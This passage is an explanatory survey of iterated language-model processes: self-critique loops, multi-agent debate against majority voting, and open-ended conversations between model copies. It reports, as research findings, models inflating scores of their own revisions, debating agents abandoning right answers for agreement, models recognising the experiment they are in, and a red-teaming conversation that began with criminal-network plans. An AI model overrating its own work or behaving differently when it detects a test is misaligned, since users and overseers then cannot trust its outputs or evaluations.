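Another problem, which may grow as models improve, is that they can recognise the experiment. When the critics showed six recent models the instructions from the simulations, the models correctly guessed the experiment's purpose 65 per cent of the time. A model that recognises a telephone game might copy more carefully than usual, or produce the amusing errors the game is known for. Running the same chain with and without cues such as a mention of other AI agents would show whether this happens.

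## Does repeated self-critique make a model's answer more accurate?

Developers use self-critique loops to try to improve on a first draft, whereas a retelling loop can at best preserve what it received. Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine, a loop of criticism and revision, did especially well on tasks such as writing dialogue, where people or GPT-4 chose the version they preferred. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 20 per cent across tasks for Self-Refine, but calls its gains in mathematics modest, even with help from outside signals.

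Readers may prefer a revised answer that is fuller and friendlier but repeats the draft's mistake. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues argued that models did not improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Comparing a revised answer with a single first answer is also unfair, because the model could use the time spent on revisions to answer several times from scratch and take the most common result. According to Wan and colleagues, Huang's team showed that this method, called majority voting, can beat self-correction when both use the same number of answers. Guey and Bougault (2026) note in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* that a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no consensus that models reliably fix their own mistakes without an external signal.

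### Repairs and spoiled answers

A round of revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let c be the share of wrong answers that a round repairs, e the share of right answers that it spoils, and a the accuracy. Then

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)aₜ + c(1 − aₜ)

This is the clerks' formula with "right" and "wrong" in place of Smith and Smyth. Accuracy therefore approaches c/(c + e), and each round multiplies its distance from that limit by 1 − c − e.

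Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, and each round of self-critique corrects 10 per cent of the wrong answers and makes 5 per cent of the right ones wrong. The first round corrects two answers but makes four wrong, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy drops to 78 per cent, then to about 73 per cent after five rounds, and eventually approaches 67 per cent. A model with the same rates that started at 50 per cent would improve towards the same limit.

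A round of self-critique raises accuracy only if c/e is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before the round, c is the share of wrong answers the round corrects, and e is the share of right answers it makes wrong. This threshold rises with accuracy. At 80 per cent accuracy, c must be more than four times e, and at 95 per cent, more than 19 times.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models from 2023 and 2024. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers of which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent were right. Its accuracy moved to the same value each time, so better starting answers helped only temporarily. But the researchers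 repeated the question with the latest answer in view and didn't ask for any criticism, so a loop that keeps every draft and criticism may behave differently.

The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally easy to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 repaired 68 per cent of its errors over three rounds, while a more accurate DeepSeek model repaired only 20 per cent, nearly all in the first round. If the repair rate were constant, DeepSeek would have kept fixing errors in the later rounds. The paper's explanation is that a model can fix a slip in calculation more easily than a wrong approach to the problem, and that slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. If that holds generally, stronger models are at a double disadvantage because they have more right answers to spoil and their remaining errors are harder to repair.

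### What happens in a single round

Wan and colleagues counted the repaired and spoiled answers after one round of Self-Refine. They tested GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which already check their work at length before they answer. Dividing their counts by the number of answers that were wrong or right beforehand gives the two rates:

| Model and task | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after | Limit if the rates stayed constant |
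|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 17% | 33% | 65% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, sorting words | 86% | 55% | 17% | 79% | 76% |
| o3-mini, 2024 competition maths | 80% | 50% | 8% | 83% | 86% |
| o3-mini, checkmate in one move | 35% | 6% | 54% | 20% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 85% | 33% | 45% | 52% | 43% |

GPT-4o doubled its score on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Its revised answers were right about a third of the time whether its first answer had been right (35 per cent) or wrong (33 per cent). It was therefore not identifying which answers needed work, and having the draft seems to have helped little. Across all five tasks, one round of revision raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 34 to 36 per cent but lowered o3-mini's from 73 to 70 and DeepSeek-R1's from 69 to 61.

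These figures probably make self-critique look worse than it usually is. Wan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier self-correction methods had failed, and each task had fewer than a hundred problems. Some answers counted as spoiled may have been right but in the wrong format. Another method, which used a checklist, lowered o3-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 from 87 per cent to zero, and bad arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain that drop.

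In the researchers' own method, the model writes a general description of the problem, including its variables and constraints, before answering again with its draft still in view. This raised the averages of all the models they tested at this stage, GPT-4o's from 34 to 51 per cent. The step between two attempts can therefore matter as much as making a second attempt.

The form of the answer also affects how often models correct wrong answers and how often they abandon right ones. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two sets of questions, one about ambiguous pronouns and the other about common misconceptions. The models answered the same questions either in their own words or by choosing from a list, then revised their answers up to five times. In free text, they often changed their answers. Many early changes corrected mistakes,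 but later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When choosing from a list, the models seldom changed their answers, whether right or wrong. In both formats, accuracy mostly levelled off after one or two rounds.

If the model repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones at constant rates, the formula would move accuracy steadily towards its limit from one side, so early gains could not be followed by losses. Either the repair rate falls once the easy errors are fixed, or the spoiling rate rises as earlier attempts accumulate in the model's context. Inconsistent grading could add to the apparent changes, since other models judged the free-text answers.

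### How a wrong draft affects the next attempt

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put wrong draft solutions in the prompts of 11 reasoning models to isolate the effect of earlier attempts. They selected problems that good open models solved on some attempts and failed on others, and told each model to check the draft before writing a new solution. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B (a small open model from OpenAI) was right in 52 per cent of attempts without a draft and 18 per cent with one wrong draft.

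The strongest models' accuracy fell much less. Over four sets of competition problems, a wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about four. GPT-5's accuracy didn't fall on one of the sets, and Gemini 3 Pro's didn't fall on two others. Differences this small are uncertain because each set had only 10 to 21 problems.

The repair rate c is the model's success rate when it is given a wrong draft. Its success rate without a draft shows how well it could do by discarding the draft and starting again. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B would have done three times as well by starting again as by revising. When the researchers then let it revise its own answers, both right and wrong, over several rounds, its average accuracy gradually fell. When it instead answered each question several times independently and took a majority vote,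 accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers.

Cheng and colleagues tested what models take from a wrong draft using the Game of 24, in which four numbers must be combined with arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4, but no solution begins by adding the two eights, so a model that keeps this step from a draft will fail however it changes the others. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, and the difference between two expressions measured by the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, the models' new expressions were closer to the wrong draft than were expressions they wrote without seeing it.

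These models stay too close to what they have just read, whereas the participants in Bartlett's chains drifted towards what they already expected.

Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when the model was told that the draft was wrong. In cases where the models had themselves correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. A model can therefore recognise that a draft is wrong and still reason along similar lines.

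### Does a model overrate its own work?

Self-critique also requires a way to judge whether a revision is an improvement. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) defines a model's self-bias as the average difference between the scores it gives its own text and the scores people give. If a model raises its score for a translation from 70 to 90 over several revisions while human readers still give it 70, its bias has grown from 0 to 20. In the study, self-bias grew during refinement in six models, across many languages and tasks. The models increasingly made corrections that raised their own scores without improving the text. Larger models were less biased, and accurate external feedback also reduced the bias.

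This gap can appear even if a model has no preference for its own writing. A critic that misses a mistake in the first draft will probably miss it in the second. Each round then removes the faults the critic can detect, and the score it gives rises while the other faults remain.

Guey and Bougault tested more directly whether models defend their own work. They gave models instructions that a simple program can check, such as to write in capitals or include a certain word. When a draft broke one of these instructions, they found an edit that fixed it without breaking any other. They then asked both the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, and a different model whether to accept the edit. Across 85 drafts by four mid-range models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3 per cent of the edits and the other models rejected 20.4 per cent. The difference was −5.1 percentage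 points (95 per cent confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test found no sign that models defend their own drafts, although it could have missed a small effect.

Guey and Bougault acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The outside judges came from other model families and differed greatly in strictness, rejecting between 9 and 44 per cent of the edits depending on whose drafts they judged, and a strict judge could hide a writer's reluctance to accept edits. Still, in 38 of 39 rejections, the writers gave a flaw in the edit as the reason, rather than mere preference. One edit, for instance, ruined the rhyme scheme of a limerick, which the checking program would not detect.

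The two studies are compatible, because a vague judgement of quality leaves more room for bias than a yes-or-no decision about a specific edit. Guey and Bougault also supplied the correct edit, while a model in a self-critique loop has to find it itself.

### Which instructions make a loop settle or wander?

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran four models through 12-turn loops on code, mathematics and scientific ideas, using 50 problems of each type. After the first turn, each model saw only its previous output and an instruction such as "improve it". The best models' programs passed their tests most often at the start, up to 90 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4, but pass rates often fell almost to zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs also grew to more than forty times their original length.

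This test was harsher than Self-Refine, in which the model can always reread the request. A model that can no longer see the task may rename a variable or change an output format that the tests depend on. The experiment is good evidence against asking for endless improvements without showing the model the specification, but weaker evidence against self-critique in general.

In mathematics, accuracy rose over the 12 turns, from 32 to 45 per cent for Claude and from 7 to 41 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. With an instruction to explain each step in more detail, Llama reached 82 per cent. That is surprisingly high for a small model on difficult competition problems, and the Gemini model used for grading may have graded long explanations too leniently, even though it had the reference answers. With an instruction to try a different method, final accuracy was only around 20 per cent or lower.

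Javaji and colleagues also measured how far each output had moved in meaning from the first. They compared the two texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together when texts have similar meanings, and subtracted their similarity from 1. After 11 requests for more novelty, the distance was 0.73 for Claude's ideas and only 0.38 for Llama's, although Llama's final texts were more than 16 times as long as its first. Code usually grew longer but changed little in meaning, so repeated revision can make a correct answer wrong while keeping it close to the first version.

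Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, used embeddings to classify loops by the path their texts take. A loop is contractive if its texts end up within one small region, oscillatory if they alternate between several, and exploratory if they never settle. Tacheny ran an 8-billion-parameter model for 50 steps under each of two instructions, starting from the same sentence. One instruction asked the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. The average similarity between successive versions was above 0.85, and their similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. The other instruction asked for a summary and then an abstract negation of the main idea. The average similarity between successive sentences was below 0.5, and the loop never settled.

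The instruction can therefore determine whether the same model's loop settles, although how settled it looks depends on how tightly a cluster is defined. Under Tacheny's different definitions, the "contractive" path formed one, two or five clusters. Because the experiment used only one starting sentence, it cannot show whether other sentences would lead to the same region. Tacheny also did not measure whether the sentences were true, and a false sentence would be just as easy to polish.

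### When refinement helps

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines self-critique with majority voting. A model writes eight separate solutions to a mathematics problem. In each of four rounds, it reworks, criticises and corrects every solution. The most common answer after the last round is the model's final answer. If one solution goes wrong during revision, the other seven can outvote it.

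On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29 per cent with ordinary voting to 58 per cent. The more capable Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 79 to 82 per cent, Ministral 8B from 59 to 66, and Llama 3.1 8B from 50 to 56. Results on the hardest competition problems were mixed.

These gains are real, but they required much more computing. Each refined solution needs 13 calls to the model, one for the draft and three for each round, so the method makes 104 calls where ordinary voting makes eight. Bilal and colleagues did not test ordinary voting with the same amount of computing, so their results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose objection concerned comparisons using equal amounts of computing.

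The critique step also contributed less than the method's description suggests. When the researchers removed it and kept the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 56 per cent on MATH, so most of its improvement came from working through the problem again. More rounds did not consistently help. On a smaller set of competition problems, Ministral scored 45 per cent after two rounds, 35 after three, 43 after four and 40 after five.

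### What training and outside feedback change

Developers can train a model to give more useful criticism. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded each critique according to how often another model judged the resulting revision better than the original answer, with ties counting half. With Llama 2 7B as the critic, this training raised the revisions' win rate on new problems from 71 to 81 per cent. Rewarding critiques that a judge model preferred raised it only to 72 per cent, so a critique that sounds better may not be more useful. Language models also judged the revisions in these tests, but accuracy rose on benchmarks with known answers too.

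Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a draft when it found an error and solve the problem from the beginning. On the 2024 AIME problems, its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 18 to 41 per cent, still below the 52 per cent it had scored without one. On the 2025 problems, the gain was only two points. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts, so the training raised both the repair rate and the spoiling rate in the formula.

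An external check can reduce the spoiling rate without this drawback, because the model can stop revising once an answer passes. If the model in the earlier example corrected 10 per cent of its wrong answers per round and never changed a right one, its accuracy would rise from 80 to 88 per cent in five rounds instead of falling to 73. Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect check by stopping as soon as an answer was correct, and accuracy approached 100 per cent. This is an upper bound because the simulation used the answer key. Under that procedure, even a model that guessed at random would eventually get a multiple-choice question right.

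Program tests come close to this ideal when they cover everything the program must do. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models received the results of running their code and tried again. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept solving more problems over successive rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini usually levelled off after one or two. So good feedback is not enough if the model cannot work out what caused the failure.

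*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) describes a similar loop for logic puzzles. A model translates the puzzle into formal rules, and a separate program called a solver searches for an answer that satisfies them. Allowing the model to revise its rules raised average accuracy from 55 to 78 per cent. The solver can flag rules that are badly written or contradict one another, but the model itself has to check whether they describe the right puzzle. Models sometimes approved wrong answers, though stronger models did so less often.

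## Does debate among models correct errors or only produce agreement?

A model that revises alone has only its own draft to work from. In multi-agent debate, it also receives other agents' attempts, and one of them may have the correct version of a step it got wrong. In Du and colleagues' procedure, the agents are usually copies of one model, and their most common answer after the last round becomes the group's answer. Unlike opponents in judged debate, the agents don't have to defend a side.

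A vote among five separate answers beats a single answer, so when five debating agents do better than one, the reason may be the vote rather than the debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by comparing the vote after a debate with a vote on the agents' first answers.

### Why an exchange of answers need not help

In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. Let α₁ be the number for the right answer and A the total of all the numbers. The agent gives the right answer with probability p = α₁/A. (Strictly, it first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws an answer from those. The overall chance is the same.) After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for every agent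 that gave that answer, itself included. If c of n agents were right, its new belief in the right answer is

p′ = (α₁ + c) / (A + n)

When all agents start with the same beliefs and see all n answers, each answer is right with probability p, so the expected number of right answers, c, is np. Since α₁ = pA, the expected new belief in the right answer is (pA + np)/(A + n) = p, which makes that belief a martingale.

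The same mathematics governs Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability. Suppose that an urn holds three balls marked "correct" and two marked "wrong". Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another of the same kind. The share of correct balls rises to 4/6 with probability 3/5 and falls to 3/6 with probability 2/5, so the expected share is

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

The expected share of correct balls stays at 3/5 however many draws follow, but the share in each urn changes. The first draw can move it by ten percentage points, while a draw from an urn of a hundred balls moves it by less than one. Each urn therefore tends to settle near the share its early draws produced, and about 31 per cent of urns end up with mostly wrong balls.

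Suppose five agents start with this belief. Before they see one another's answers, each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time, and all five agree in 9 per cent of cases. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but all five agree in 12 per cent of cases and the vote is right only 67 per cent of the time. The agents agree more because they have all updated on the same answers. This also makes the vote slightly worse, because voting works by letting separate errors cancel out.

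This result depends on agents counting answers and ignoring the reasoning behind them. It also implies that an agent that rereads only its own answers keeps its average accuracy, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B moved to the same accuracy from every starting point. The martingale is therefore better treated as a baseline than as a law, which is how *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses it. That paper reports that debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B showed a persistent gain.

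### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues ran groups of five agents on seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

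Debate beat voting on some tests. On common-sense questions, for example, Qwen scored 86 per cent after two rounds of debate and 83 per cent with voting. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within two points of each other on all four tests.

Earlier studies had reported that debate beat voting, and Choi and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to the software that extracted the agents' answers. With an earlier study's extraction method, debate scored 75 per cent on the school mathematics problems and voting scored 67. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89 per cent and voting 94. If the software misses many correct answers in the first round but finds them in later rounds, debate will seem to have corrected errors that the agents hadn't made.

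Choi and colleagues also plotted the average agent's accuracy in each round and took the nearly flat curves as support for the martingale. The fit is uneven. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent in medicine over five rounds but fell from 49 to 40 in formal logic. The curves also seem to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent solved 81 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but the arithmetic curve begins at 54. If so, the first exchange made the answers much worse, unless the limit on reply length cut off many of the longer debate answers.

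### From right answers to wrong ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in all ten combinations, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent. But debate helped six of the ten groups on school mathematics, and on MMLU a group with one agent of each kind rose from 58 to 63 per cent. Each run used only 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

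When agents changed their answers, they moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. As with self-critique, an accurate group has more right answers to lose, but this can't explain why the Mistral agents became less accurate on MMLU, since they started with mostly wrong answers. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it.

Wynn and colleagues suspected that the agents favoured agreement over accuracy, so they told the agents to maximise a total payoff of 1 for each right answer and 0 otherwise. This did not significantly reduce the number of changes from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases the number rose. The agents may still have favoured agreement, but a simpler explanation could also be that they were unable to tell sound arguments from flawed ones, which an incentive to be right would not fix.

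### How a group becomes unanimous

Real agents reach agreement much faster than the agents in Choi and colleagues' model. Suppose that three of five agents have the right answer. If every agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen agent in each round, they will eventually all agree, and they will be right with probability 3/5. This is the same process as the coin chain, with the number of right agents in place of the number of heads. If every agent instead adopts the majority answer, they all agree on the right one after one round. But if only two of the five had been right, they would have been outvoted.

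Copying the majority makes individual agents more accurate without improving the group's answer. In the earlier example, each agent's accuracy would rise from 60 to 68 per cent, while the majority vote's accuracy would stay at 68. Better individual answers after a debate therefore don't prove that the debate achieved more than a vote would have.

According to Wynn and colleagues, Estornell and Liu (2024) found that when most agents give the same answer, the others tend to adopt it, whether or not it is correct, and called this a "tyranny of the majority."

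In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of debate with three small open models: the recent Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, and the older Llama 3.1 8B. They compared groups of three debating agents with groups whose agents reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing one another's. When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the group settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

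After three rounds, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear gain for Llama. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than among agents that reconsidered alone. Some increase is unavoidable when agents agree more often, but it does harm if someone reads the agreement as confirmation.

To express how much confirmation the agreement provides, Batra and colleagues calculated the number of independent voters to which three agents are equivalent:

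n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. The three agents count as three voters if they err independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where they had disagreed at first, the agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate. Agents that reconsidered alone still counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

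Agents often change their answers before they have written any argument. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages. Among Qwen agents that would later change their answer in a debate, 65 per cent already gave the new answer then, compared with 22 per cent of those that changed it while reconsidering alone. The reasoning these agents go on to write may only justify a choice they have already made.

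The agents responded to the reasoning in the messages they read. For Qwen, seeing only the other agents' answer multiplied the odds of adopting it by about 1.8, and seeing their reasoning without the answer multiplied the odds by 3.7. But labelling another agent's message as the reader's own earlier opinion, without changing the text, also increased its influence, roughly doubling the odds for Qwen and almost quadrupling them for Gemma. An agent can therefore be influenced by both an argument's content and its supposed source.

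When agents agree quickly, a later check is less able to correct their errors. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong group decision was unanimous by the third round. Adding a verifier's vote before the debate could correct some decisions, but adding it afterward had no effect because the rest of the group already agreed. A check is therefore more useful on the agents' first answers, while they still disagree.

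### When one argument can outweigh a majority

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They assume that each response reflects a hidden "concept", roughly an understanding of the question. An agent that reads several responses works out which concept best explains them all. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two concepts are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence from each response.

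Suppose the right understanding of a problem and a particular misunderstanding are equally likely at first. One agent gives a careful, correct solution that is 20 times as likely to come from the right understanding as from the misunderstanding. Two others give sloppy solutions that are each twice as likely to come from the misunderstanding. The odds in favour of the right understanding are then 20/(2 × 2), or 5 to 1, although the agents would vote two to one for the wrong answer.

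If the agents see only each other's answers, without the reasoning, every answer may carry the same weight, say 3 to 1 in its favor. When one agent disagrees with two, the odds that the lone agent is right are then 3/(3 × 3), or 1 to 3, so the majority wins.

The proof that debate can beat a vote requires at least one first response that fits the right concept better than any other. It also assumes that a response depends only on the concept behind it, not on the wording of the question or the earlier discussion. Under these and some technical conditions, the proof guarantees that debate improves on the first vote, but not by how much.

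Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that this proof and the martingale result are compatible because they describe different conditions. This is right, but the conditions differ in whether a correct response is more persuasive than a wrong one, not in whether a correct answer is present. Pólya's urn also contains correct balls, but their expected share does not rise without that advantage. Whether correct responses have it is an empirical question about the agents.

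Multiplying evidence can also make matters worse. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes a similar formula by Estornell and Liu and warns that debate can entrench a misconception when the responses are correlated. If two agents make the same mistake for the same reason, the formula counts it twice, just as Navarro and colleagues' jurors counted one trial twice. Different models can also share mistakes, so using several does not guarantee independent evidence.

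### Giving correct answers more influence

Choi and colleagues tried to make correct answers more persistent. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. With two rounds, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 73 to 76 per cent, still slightly below the 77 per cent for voting without debate. In another version, agents kept every correct answer they found, and the average reached 83 per cent after five rounds. That version used the answer key to identify correct answers, so it shows how much a reliable check could add to debate.

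In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the starting answers and the weight of each answer. To diversify the starting answers, they generated ten and chose five that included as many different ones as possible. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent.

In the urn model, selecting for variety replaces some of the balls before the first draw but leaves the later draws neutral. It could even do harm, because if eight of the ten answers are right, it will favour the two wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as others. The evidence for that assumption is weak, since the correlation between initial diversity and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across six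 tests, starting with diverse answers beat ordinary voting by about one point on average.

Their second change drops the assumption that all answers count equally. Each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others are supposed to give confident answers more weight. In the urn, this is like adding two balls after a correct draw but one after a wrong draw. The expected share then rises from 0.60 to 3/5 × 5/7 + 2/5 × 3/6, or about 0.63. But this works only if confident answers are more often right, and language models tend to be overconfident. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the agents to state their own confidence accurately and to use the confidence other agents state.

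Together, the two changes beat voting by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Another version started with the same diverse answers and trained agents to combine them, but didn't reward accurate confidence. It beat voting by 1.5 points for Llama but did not beat it for Qwen. The confidence reward therefore seems to explain Qwen's gain but less than half of Llama's.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, drop the assumption that agents only count answers. In their model, an agent also performs a "private critique", its own assessment of the solutions it has read. Let δ be the weight that this critique adds to the right answer beyond what the agent's existing belief would lead one to expect. If the critique adds a total weight of m and each of n answers adds a weight of w, the expected change in belief is

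δ / (A + m + wn)

If δ is positive, belief in the right answer tends to rise. But A grows with every round, so the same critique has less and less effect. If five agents start with A = 5, m = w = 1 and δ = 0.2, the first round raises the expected belief by 1.8 percentage points and the tenth by only 0.3. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Together these effects could explain why debates often improve early and then decline.

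To make critique more useful, Liu and colleagues had a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, gave it two of them, and rewarded it for then reaching the right answer. The more successful version paired solutions with the two most common answers, so the model had to choose between its own most frequent conclusions. The comparison models received similar reinforcement learning without the debate step. Groups of five agents then took four mathematics tests, with a single exchange in the debate. Their average scores were:

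| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Self-debate training: vote | Self-debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

For the largest model, debate went from 0.6 points worse than voting to 4.9 points better. This is the strongest evidence here that agents can learn to use one another's work, but the debate required twice as many answers as the vote. When the trained 8B model voted over 32 answers on three of the tests and four on the other, it averaged 65.0 per cent, more than the debate. A vote among ten answers would be a fairer comparison.

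Yoa and colleagues replace debate among equal agents with a system led by one agent. The leader answers first. If the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest uncertainty, it consults other agents one at a time, beginning with a critic. Otherwise its first answer stands. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2 per cent this way, compared with 86.4 for a vote among seven answers and 74.8 for ordinary debate. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 65.2 per cent, compared with 62.7 for voting and 62.1 for debate. On the three mathematics tests, GPT-4.1 mini scored from zero to 1.9 points higher with this method than with voting.

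The method reduced token use much more than it improved accuracy. On those 500 problems, Gemini used about 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with this method, compared with 5,200 with voting and 11,800 with debate. The method's weakness is that a confident mistake never reaches a second agent. About one in seven of the models' highest-confidence answers was wrong.

These methods change how agents use answers that all come from the same question. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) instead gives agents different information, which violates the martingale's assumption of identical inputs. It cites a proof by Shin (2026) that a closed debate cannot gain information about the truth. A closed debate can still become more accurate, because agents may not yet have worked out everything the question implies. But if the question lacks a needed fact, at least one agent has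 to supply it.

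## Where do open-ended conversations between models end up?

Two models in an open-ended conversation have no set question to return to, as they would in a debate, so each has little to respond to except the other's last message. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests, 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. The copies then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or blank messages. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, apply the 90 per cent figure to this spiritual ending, but the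 system card gives only "most" for that stage.

The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, an average of 96 times in each. The average for the spiral emoji, 15 per conversation, is less informative because a single conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual exchange. But such exchanges also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of test conversations where Opus 4 had a task or role. In one, where a tester was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Opus 4 began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended with short lines of verse about a "gateless gate".

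### How the ending varies between models

Newer Claude models end their conversations differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic paired several models with copies of themselves and ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The spiritual ending appeared in 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's conversations and in no conversations by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57 per cent of its conversations by exchanging single emojis. Mythos Preview wrote coherently for longer, but 55 per cent of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking.

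The topics changed too. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. So an ending that is very consistent within one model can disappear a generation later.

Conversations between models other than Claude can also turn spiritual. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages, and a language model sorted the conversations into six phases. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the two spiritual phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

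The two studies counted different things, which may explain why the result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the ending vanished with the 4.5 generation. Anthropic describes the ending as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues also included calmer, meditative conversations. They also told each copy in the prompt that it was an AI agent talking to another one and should "engage authentically and thoughtfully", which may encourage talk about the nature of AI.

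Users of an online forum have catalogued other endings. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and decision rules together, even when prompted not to. The OLMo 3 models had no characteristic ending. They talked about various subjects, and some of their conversations got stuck in a series of slightly reworded goodbyes.

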